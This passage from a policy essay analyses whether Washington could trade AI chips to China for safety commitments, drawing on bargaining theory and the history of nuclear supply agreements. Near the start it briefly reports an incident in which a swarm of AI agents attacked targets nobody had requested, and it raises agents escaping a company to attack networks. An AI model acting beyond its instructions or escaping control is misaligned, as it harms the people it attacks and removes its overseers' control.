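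Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib also favour pressure. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. McGuire would build the largest possible lead and negotiate afterwards, but if Goldstein and Salib are right, China would still refuse to sign unless the agreement gave it some way to catch up. If Washington would throttle access to compute, their plan is quite close to a chips-for-safety deal, since China would end up with more compute by agreeing than by refusing.

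Washington carried out part of McGuire's programme with its November 2026 rule on remote access. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump two days later. One meeting is too little evidence to show whether pressure drives Beijing away from safety talks, let alone whether it makes Beijing more willing to accept limits.

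### Cooperating while the controls stay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both safety cooperation with China and strict chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow down after an incident involving OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work among their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

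In the same essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", and he called for continued restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to the country, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He expected his measures to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarizes the final step as pursuing coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

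Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this position contradictory in the People's Daily Online article, but it is coherent from an American point of view. In a policy paper published in May, Anthropic said export controls had helped protect the democracies' lead in compute. According to Domino Theory's summary, the paper argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead lets American developers slow down without being overtaken, but selling China more chips during the slowdown would quickly use up that lead.

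Xiang's complaint is stronger when one considers what China would gain. It would get some safety, because agents that escape from an American company could also attack Chinese networks. But it would have to accept limits on its own AI while a rival deliberately pulled further ahead. Amodei does not say why Beijing would agree, though he concedes that some of his steps may be much harder to achieve than others. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute.

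Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. That is a good reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, but it doesn't show that it's wrong.

### What Beijing says it wants

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei on 14 September, when its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents a commerce ministry statement about American "technological hegemony" as Beijing's answer, but the ministry issued that statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared. It was responding to American accusations that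 Chinese companies distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

The commerce ministry's statement is the more useful guide to a possible bargain. The ministry accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and offered talks on AI risks based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A longer Chinese report from China News Service (Yin, 2026) adds the charge that Washington is turning AI resources that should be openly and fairly available into the property of a few companies.

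If Beijing means this, Washington has nothing to trade, because restoring China's access to compute would only correct a wrong. China's foreign ministry also called the November rule "typical economic coercion", as China.org.cn's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026) reported. China does not offer a safety commitment in return for chips in any of these statements. But governments often denounce a restriction in public and bargain over it in private, as China did with rare earths and export controls in 2025. Chinese negotiators would probably still need a text that let them describe any exchange as cooperation between equals.

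Beijing also denies that it is behind. In July, answering questions about planned American sanctions, the commerce ministry said that some Chinese models were already in the lead (Xinhua, in Chinese, 2026). This makes it awkward for Beijing to admit that it needs American chips. Chinese companies are more open about their needs, and McGuire cites the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba among those who say their companies are short of compute.

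The Chinese specialists Global Times interviewed mostly doubted American motives. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy in Beijing, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington and called for coordination among major economies. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote, so these specialists are a poor sample of Chinese opinion. The people Mallaby met sounded more worried about AI itself.

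A Global Times editorial argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). This may be true if developers who can't learn about one another's accidents repeat them. But that is a reason to share information about accidents, which Washington could do without selling China chips.

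### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Estimates of the American lead differ widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. Mallaby says about six months, and McGuire says eight. These differences matter because the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months, according to McGuire. At that rate, a lead of two to three months means models roughly one and a half times as capable at hacking, eight months means four times, and the 24 months that McGuire hopes for means 64 times.

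A small lead over China also doesn't prove that the controls failed, because China might have caught up without them. The cloud rentals that were legal until November 2026 make the controls' effect even harder to judge. McGuire conceded in the podcast debate that DeepSeek could have trained an entire model on American cloud services without breaking the law.

McGuire's case depends more on chips than on current models. He estimates that China will make about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. He says Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's and that, under Huawei's own plans, the gap will grow to about 17 times within two years. He predicts that without large imports, China may by 2027 or 2028 lack the compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If Chinese developers keep pace through 2028 despite the new rule on rentals, his case for waiting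 will look much weaker. If they fall well behind, the controls will be more useful to Washington as a barrier, and Beijing will have more reason to offer concessions to have them removed.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. McGuire told Mallaby that a world in which the United States and China jointly managed AI would be "profoundly more risky" than one with a large American advantage, and that a bigger lead is always better than a smaller one. Mallaby supported the controls in 2023 because he too wanted that advantage, but he now gives more weight to the harm that terrorists and criminals could do. Amodei and Anthropic think democracies must lead because they would set better rules for the technology. Beijing insists on equality. An official who shares McGuire's view could accept all of Mallaby's claims about open-weight models and still refuse to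 sell China the chips, because that official considers a stronger China one of the dangers.

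## When can access to a technology buy restraint from a rival?

McGuire's objection depends on whether Chinese restraint would make the United States safer by more than a stronger China would endanger it. Beijing has to decide whether the chips are worth the commitments it would make in return. Both sides have to prefer the deal to no deal, and keep preferring it once it has begun. Political scientists have studied these conditions for decades, mostly in relation to wars and weapons.

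### The bargaining range

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a year of access to American compute is worth 10 to China, and the tests and release limits it promises in return reduce that benefit by 4. The promises are worth 7 to the United States, which expects China's additional compute to do it 5 units of harm. China gains 6 and the United States gains 2, so both should sign. The bargaining range is the set of terms that leave both sides better off.

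If the expected harm is 8, the United States loses 1 from the trade. China could still make the trade worthwhile for both sides by adding something worth between 1 and 6, such as cash or a supply of minerals. If the harm is 14, the United States loses 7, which is more than China's whole gain, so China couldn't cover the loss and still benefit. Cash may also be a poor remedy for a military danger, since the revenue from the 25% duty on H200 chips doesn't make Chinese missiles less accurate.

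Fearon (1995) used the same reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to ask why states fight. Suppose two states dispute a territory, one has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cause each losses worth a tenth of the territory's value. The stronger state should accept any division that gives it more than 50%, and its rival should be willing to let it have up to 70%. That range exists because a settlement avoids the losses of war. A trade in technology is not guaranteed to have such a range. If the talks fail, the controls stay in place, and Washington may prefer that to any terms China would accept.

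Even when there is a range of deals both sides would accept, they may fail to agree on one, because each gains by hiding its true position. Before going to war with Russia in 1904, Japanese leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians believed. Fearon explains that the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply told them so, and that revealing how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Similarly, China has reason to play down its need for chips and exaggerate the burden of safety testing, and Washington has reason to hide how much it wants the tests. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, a government that looks too eager for a nuclear arms control deal may convince its rival that it will make concessions in other disputes to get one.

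### Gains that a rival can use

Scholars have long argued about whether states care only about their own gains from a deal or also about whether a rival gains more, a concern known as relative gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces this concern to the constraints states face, not to their preferences. On this view, a government minds a rival's gain when the rival could later use it against that government, so relative gains should be counted as part of the estimated harm.

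If each unit of benefit that China draws from the chips does the United States half a unit of harm, the total harm is 5 and the trade goes ahead. If each unit of benefit does a full unit of harm, the total is 10, and the United States refuses unless China adds something. In a pure contest, where whatever helps one side hurts the other equally, China would also count the 7 units of American benefit as its own loss, and no terms could satisfy both.

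The United States and China share some dangers, so their interests are not entirely opposed. A pathogen built with the help of an open-weight model, for example, could kill people in both countries, so both would benefit from preventing it. China should therefore be more willing to trade commitments for chips when the commitments address shared dangers than when they slow its AI industry, which Beijing would count as an American gain at its own expense.

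The number of competitors matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less among larger numbers. With several rivals, a state that refuses a profitable trade with one of them may fall behind the rest. The United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else in AI that they are close to the unfavourable two-state case.

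### Goods that shift power

The example so far assumes that the terms will last. Fearon describes a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to none but at least one would later have a reason to break it. The problem is especially severe when states bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the stronger position to press for more. The refusal may have helped cause a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

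Chips can create the same difficulty. Suppose that after the first shipment, the chips China already holds would give it 7 of the 10 units each year even if Washington sent no more. Further deliveries are then worth only 3 units to China, less than the 4 it loses through restraint. China can credibly threaten to stop testing its models unless it gets better chips or easier tests. If Washington foresees this, it may refuse to send the first shipment, although both governments would have preferred the original terms.

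This can happen without bad faith. In Fearon's account, the governments understand each other's motives perfectly, but their situation gives one of them a reason to renege. Powell makes the general point in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that bargainers can commit to today's division but not to future ones.

Fearon also finds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest feasible transfer of land would abruptly change the military odds. He took up the theory again in a later paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). This limit is encouraging for chips, which are much easier to divide than islands. Washington could license a few thousand at a time, so that no single delivery would give China much new leverage, and stop if China stopped testing.

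But small deliveries add up to a large stock, and their effect may increase suddenly. If a developer needs 100,000 linked chips to train a frontier model, the shipment that brings it to that number matters far more than earlier ones.

### A deal that repeats

Instalments turn one exchange into many, so each side can respond to what the other did last time. A simple model shows how much restraint such a deal can support. It uses five quantities:

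- v is the value of access to the buyer in each period, over and above its outside option.
- c is what complying costs the buyer in each period.
- p is the chance that the seller catches cheating in a given period.
- d is the discount factor, the weight that the buyer gives to the next period compared with this one. At 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today.
- r is the share of the access's value that the seller can take away after it catches the buyer.

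A buyer that cheats for one period saves c. With probability p, the seller catches it and withdraws what it can. From the next period on, the buyer loses r·v but also stops paying c, so its net loss is r·v − c in every later period. A loss of one unit in every period from the next one onwards is worth d/(1 − d) today, which is 9 when d is 0.9. Cheating therefore does not pay if:

c ≤ p × d/(1 − d) × (r·v − c)

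Collecting the terms in c and dividing by v gives:

**c/v ≤ r·d·p / (1 − d + d·p)**

The left side is the cost of restraint as a share of the value of access. In the original example, that share was 4/10, or 0.4. The table shows the highest share at which the buyer still complies when d is 0.9.

| Chance of catching cheating in each period (p) | Seller can withdraw all the value (r = 1) | Seller can withdraw half (r = 0.5) |
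|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

With a period of one year, and if Washington could take back all the access, China would comply if it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year but cheat if the chance were one in fifty. Better monitoring helps most when monitoring is poor. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.1 triples the limit, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the limit only from 0.82 to 0.90.

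Halving r halves the limit at every level of monitoring. A seller that catches cheating a tenth of the time but can withdraw everything can ask for slightly more restraint than one that catches it half the time and can withdraw half. This is a strong argument for remote access, where r is fairly close to 1, although customers keep the AI models they trained before the seller cut them off. With shipped chips, the seller can withhold only replacements and newer chips.

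The United States, as the seller, also has to keep its promise. China would know at once if the chips stopped arriving, so detection is certain and the limit becomes r·d, where r is now the share of its restraint that China can withdraw. In the example, the United States bears 5 units of harm for restraint worth 7, a ratio of 0.71, so it would keep supplying chips only if China could withdraw at least about four-fifths of that restraint. China could withdraw some of it by ending tests of new models, but American officials would still have the results they had already seen.

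### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the seller keeps supplying a buyer that complies. Suppose Beijing sees a one-in-five chance each year that Washington will end the access whatever China does. The future then counts for less, which in effect lowers d from 0.9 to 0.72. At p = 0.1, the limit drops from 0.47 to 0.20. The limit also drops to about 0.20 if Beijing expects American chip companies to get sales restored three years after a violation.

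False alarms weaken the deal too, because a buyer that may lose access anyway has less reason to comply. If the seller wrongly punishes an honest buyer in 5% of periods, p − 0.05 replaces p in the formula's numerator, and the limit at p = 0.1 falls by half, to 0.24.

The model also assumes that v and c stay constant, but a fixed yearly shipment of chips loses value as the world's supply grows. If its value fell in proportion to the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in supply, it would drop from 10 to 4 after one year, which equals c in the example, and to 1.6 after two. A buyer that foresees this decline has less to lose by breaking the deal, even at the start. Progress in China's own chip industry would also reduce v, because v is only the value that access adds beyond what China could get without it.

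Repeated dealings discourage cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings cannot restrain them, because whoever is shot cannot respond. A chips-for-safety deal would be this fragile if one secret training run could give China a decisive lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) ranks possible AI agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race. It also treats agreements as more stable when they do more to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides. Skipping a test on one model is unlikely to decide the race, but secretly breaking a limit on training might.

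*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. In an example with assumed payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, and 1.0 from an open race. If a secret advance is detected in time, the result is an open race. A 32% chance of timely detection is then enough to make a secret advance no better than cooperation. But a government that miscalculated and tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so monitoring that is sufficient for deterrence may still give poor protection if deterrence fails.

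Gan's model also suggests that selling chips to a rival could undermine the safety commitments they are exchanged for. In the baseline, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. If it starts just as far behind but has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Even if both sides comply, chip stocks grow during the pause, cutting the baseline catch-up time to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. In the example, voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, and many chips-for-safety deals would involve no pause, but a country that cheats would surely advance faster with more compute.

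Greater patience (a higher d) makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives the parties more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will live with them longer. The formula leaves out this second effect. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) shows that states which expect to deal with each other for a long time may bargain harder and delay agreement for this reason. Washington and Beijing might therefore go years without signing a deal, even if they could keep one.

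### Inspection that reveals too much

States often refuse better monitoring, even though it could ease many of these problems. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. A deal is possible only if the reward that the monitoring state can withdraw, weighted by the chance of discovery, is at least as large as the other state's expected gain from cheating. This condition resembles the compliance formula, except that the gain includes the stronger position the state would have if secret arming succeeded, not just the cost it saves.

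Inspectors may also learn things that would help their government in a war or an arms race. Monitoring therefore has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If even the least monitoring that deters cheating reveals too much, no deal is possible. The model implies that without this problem, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

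Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also handled his personal security, so inspectors who examined the programmes would also have learned about his security. The United States was trying to overthrow him and reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, which American officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

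Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them, but factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to military ones. Inspections could have solved this problem, but British ministers feared they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of limiting a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. In this respect, AI chips are much more like aircraft factories than battleships.

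The trade-off does not always prevent an agreement. When the United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, American officials proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that they could not accept them on American soil. In the second round, the two sides settled on much narrower access. American officials devised a sensor for one production site that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party or better surveillance from outside could also help.

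A seller needs less inspection when it can withdraw more of the benefit. In the example, a seller that can withdraw all the access needs only about a 7% chance each year of catching cheating. If it can withdraw half, it needs a 44% chance. Remote access might therefore let China keep inspectors out of more of its sites, but China would then depend on machines that its rival could switch off.

### Offers and threats

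Washington could also seek restraint by threatening tighter controls. In the formula, losing a benefit and suffering a penalty of the same size give the buyer the same reason to comply. But Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, notes that a threat burdens the government making it when it fails, because the government then has to carry it out, whereas an offer does so when it succeeds. A government that expects either to work should therefore prefer the threat.

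This reasoning applies only partly to chips. The existing controls already cost American companies sales every year, much as a failed threat does, and a successful offer would bring revenue to Nvidia and the US Treasury. The main drawback for Washington is that a successful offer would strengthen its rival.

Offers between adversaries are rare because states that expect more disputes don't want to strengthen each other. A government is therefore least willing to make an offer to the rival that would most like to accept it. Threats also work poorly, because a rival that gives in may face more demands later. Drezner expects a government to offer an adversary an inducement only after it has tried coercion. American policy on chips has followed that order, though Washington asked for no safety commitments when it eased the controls.

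Any exchange between rivals also faces what Drezner calls transaction costs. Each side must be able to see what the other has done, and no court will enforce the bargain. Unless they exchange everything at once, one side gets what it wants first and may then withhold its part. Democracies reduce these costs because their leaders suffer politically for breaking promises and outsiders can see more of what their governments do.

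Drezner studied 191 attempts by the United States to use economic and military aid for influence between 1950 and 1992. Washington chose an offer over a threat in 59% of its attempts with democracies and 27% of those with other states. Its offers failed 13% of the time with democracies and 34% with other states, so about two-thirds of its offers to non-democracies worked. But because these attempts relied on aid, most of the recipients were presumably clients rather than rivals, and Washington may have made offers mainly where it expected them to succeed.

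Accepting an inducement can also make a state easier to threaten. In 1975 American intelligence found that South Korea, an ally, was seeking the components for nuclear weapons. Seoul hinted that it would give up the effort in return for help, and asked for $1.5 billion in loans for its conventional forces. Washington refused and instead threatened to stop loans and guarantees worth about $500 million, much of it for South Korea's nuclear power programme. In January 1976 Seoul cancelled its purchase of a plant that could have produced material for a bomb. The threat worked partly because earlier American help had given Washington something to withdraw.

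South Korea did not expect repeated coercion from its protector, the United States, but China would have every reason to, including on matters unrelated to safety. This would make Beijing reluctant to depend on American compute, which lowers v even as revocability raises r.

An offer can also reward bad behaviour. One of Drezner's explanations for the American refusal in 1975 is that new aid would have rewarded South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, for a secret weapons programme he had pursued despite an earlier increase in aid. The risk with AI is probably milder, because frontier models are so expensive that nobody would build one merely to trade a promise not to release it. But Beijing could easily postpone safety rules it meant to adopt anyway until Washington offered chips in return. Washington could limit its offer to conduct that goes well beyond what Chinese developers already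 do, but Beijing would still know far better than Washington what those developers would have done without the chips.

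## What did the nuclear supply regime get in return for technology?

Governments have traded nuclear technology for promises of restraint since the 1950s, and some proposals for a chips-for-safety deal borrow from that experience. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly an international agency that would hold nuclear material and hand it out for power, farming and medicine. Until then American law had kept most nuclear knowledge secret, even from allies. Under the new policy, Atoms for Peace, a country would get reactors, fuel and training in return for promising not to use them for weapons.

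The policy also served Washington's other aims by reinforcing American technological leadership and helping to contain Soviet influence, according to Hatz in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*. American officials soon noticed that supplying a country gave them leverage over it. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a 1957 National Security Council report predicting that America's lead in civil nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept checks.

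### Checking only what was supplied

Nuclear power stations and bombs need much the same materials. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs typically use about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Reactors also create plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant can extract it for new fuel or for a weapon.

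In 1954 Congress opened the way for nuclear exports through the Atomic Energy Act, but Section 123 lets American companies sell reactors and fuel only to countries that have signed an agreement on the terms, now called a 123 agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 and gradually took over much of the work of checking compliance. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'*, distinguishes the agency's safeguards, which verify that nobody is misusing civil plants or diverting their material, from its technical cooperation, which helps countries use nuclear technology. The agency therefore both inspects and promotes the nuclear industry, and Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, complains that it is unclear which job should come first.

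Safeguards work like an audit. The operator of a plant declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and reports what enters and leaves. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the operator's records, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They check whether a significant quantity is missing, which the IAEA defines as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a country breaks the rules and does not correct the violation, the agency's statute allows it to stop its assistance and ask for its material back.

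In the early years these safeguards were item-specific, covering only the supplied reactor or fuel and whatever the buyer made with it. A country could still run an uninspected reactor with engineers who had trained on the inspected one.

India's case showed that even a promise of peaceful use might be worth little. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the contracts did not provide for IAEA inspection. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The suppliers rejected this interpretation, but they had never defined "peaceful" in a way that ruled it out.

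### From the reactor to the whole country

By 1974 a larger bargain was already in force under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whoever supplied it (known as full-scope safeguards). In return, Article IV affirms their right to civil nuclear technology and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Technology was only part of what the other members were offered, because the five also promised, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament.

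The treaty left two gaps. Article IV does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can legally come very close to building a bomb. Article III requires suppliers to insist on safeguards when they sell to any country without recognised nuclear weapons, but suppliers took this to mean safeguards only on the goods they sold. A country that refused to sign could therefore buy a reactor on easier terms than one that had signed.

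After India's test, the main suppliers began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Members decide by consensus, and each applies the guidelines through its own export laws. They agreed to require safeguards on a common list of goods and to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Miller reports that in the 1970s the United States separately tried to stop or restrict exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and succeeded at least partly in every case.

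In 1978 Congress also made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states. New 123 agreements with these countries had to let Washington demand its goods back if the buyer tested a bomb, and require American consent before the buyer enriched or reprocessed American fuel. Because the United States was acting alone, buyers could turn to other suppliers. An American company had built India's Tarapur power station, and the United States had promised to fuel it until 1993. After the new law interfered with deliveries, France took over the supply in 1982.

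The Suppliers Group adopted the full-scope condition only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. By then most buyers had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, and Argentina and Brazil had agreed to them the year before. The rule therefore mattered mainly for India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never accepted full-scope safeguards.

The United States has since asked some buyers for more. Its agreements with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan required them to give up making nuclear fuel, according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. Advocates call this the "gold standard", but American officials have been reluctant to apply it generally. Both buyers also depend heavily on the United States for their security, so it is hard to know how much access to reactors contributed to their restraint.

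### The exception for India

In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to restore civil nuclear trade between their countries. India agreed to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under IAEA safeguards by 2014. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls and refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology. It kept the other eight reactors and its weapons plants closed to inspectors, and it alone would decide which future reactors to open to them.

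The Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope condition on 6 September 2008, returning to item-specific safeguards for that one customer. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that held out for stricter terms, including an end to supply if India conducted another nuclear test, but the final text provides only for consultations in that case.

Critics objected that uranium is interchangeable. India was short of it by then, and every tonne it imported for an inspected reactor freed a tonne of its own for the uninspected ones. Defenders replied that decades of refusing to supply India had not disarmed it, that it had learned to build its own reactors, and that the deal would at least bring more of them under inspection. Both points seem right. The suppliers got access to part of India's civil industry and some useful export controls, but no limit on its weapons production.

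The exception also weakened the rule for everyone else, because it rewarded a country for outlasting the embargo. Pakistan has asked for similar treatment without success. China has sold it reactors anyway, arguing that they are covered by an agreement made before China joined the Group in 2004.

Chips would be interchangeable in the same way. If inspectors checked only the American chips in Chinese data centres, China could run its civilian services on them and move its military work to chips made by Huawei.

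### Did civil technology spread the bomb?

More than 180 states now have full-scope safeguards agreements in force, though many have hardly any nuclear material to inspect. It is less clear whether the trade left fewer nuclear-armed states than there would have been without it, because the reactors and training offered in exchange for promises not to build weapons could also help a country build them.

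Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that the harm from sharing the technology outweighed the benefit of the promises. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially when they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He supported the statistics with brief histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes.

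Four scholars replied in the same journal the next year, in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had traced the danger in his own research to "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment and reprocessing technology or bomb designs. If Kroenig is right, a supplier can sell reactors fairly safely as long as it withholds the plants that make bomb material, whereas on Fuhrmann's account neither is safe to sell. Proposals to sell China chips that run models well but train them poorly depend on a distinction like Kroenig's.

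The IAEA's own help may have had a similar effect. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studies the agency's technical cooperation programme, which it describes as the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. According to Miller, they found that countries that received technical aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes enrichment and reprocessing, so this fits Kroenig's account as well as Fuhrmann's.

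All such studies face the problem that countries choose what help to seek. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign agreements for training and research. Suppliers also choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that they mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that concern for non-proliferation explained very little of the pattern. Such countries are often in dangerous regions, which could lead them both to receive help and to want the bomb. Fuhrmann tries to allow for this statistically, but researchers cannot assign nuclear help at random.

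Miller examined nuclear energy programmes instead of cooperation agreements. He counts a country as having a programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. Twenty-eight countries with programmes, including Japan and Finland, never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 countries that have pursued them since 1954, only five had an energy programme first, and only Argentina had a reactor running when it began pursuing weapons. The table gives his main comparisons.

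| Measure | With nuclear energy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
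| Years of pursuing a bomb in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The rates in the first two rows come from very few events. Miller had 592 yearly observations of countries with operating reactors, so the 0.17% represents one new weapons programme, and a second would have doubled the rate. That one programme was Argentina's, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. The 0.51% in the next row represents four programmes.

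Miller then ran nine statistical models, some of which controlled for a country's wealth and industry or its alliances, rivalries and type of government. In seven of them, nuclear energy was associated with lower odds of seeking a bomb, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of them. In the model that controlled for wealth and industry, an energy programme was associated with 40% higher odds, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds about sevenfold. He concedes that weapons programmes are so rare that a real effect could be hard to detect.

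Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. More than 20 of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so Miller does not count them as having energy programmes. Countries that signed agreements may have been curious about nuclear technology for many reasons, while those with reactors had tied their electricity supply to foreign companies. Neither study compares identical sales with and without safeguards, which would test the bargain directly. If Miller's result is correct, energy programmes help bomb makers about as much as the accompanying restraints hinder them. That would be acceptable to a supplier that wants to sell reactors, but it would be a poor result for Washington if it sold chips to a rival in order to become safer.

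### Why buyers may be easier to restrain

Miller offers two reasons why nuclear energy does not lead to more bombs. One is that it attracts attention. A country with an energy programme buys from foreign firms, employs scientists whom spies can watch, and usually has inspectors in its plants, so intelligence agencies missed much less in such countries. But they also exaggerated what they found nearly half the time, and their share of accurate assessments was about the same as for other countries. This suspicion deters cheating, but the false alarms it produces weaken a buyer's reason to comply.

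A country that cheats carefully can avoid attention by keeping its weapons programme away from imported reactors. In 1983 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that Iraq could have a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely unnoticed, and by the time of the 1991 Gulf War it was probably a few years from a crude weapon. Roberts doubts that IAEA safeguards would reliably react quickly enough even when a country diverts material from an inspected plant.

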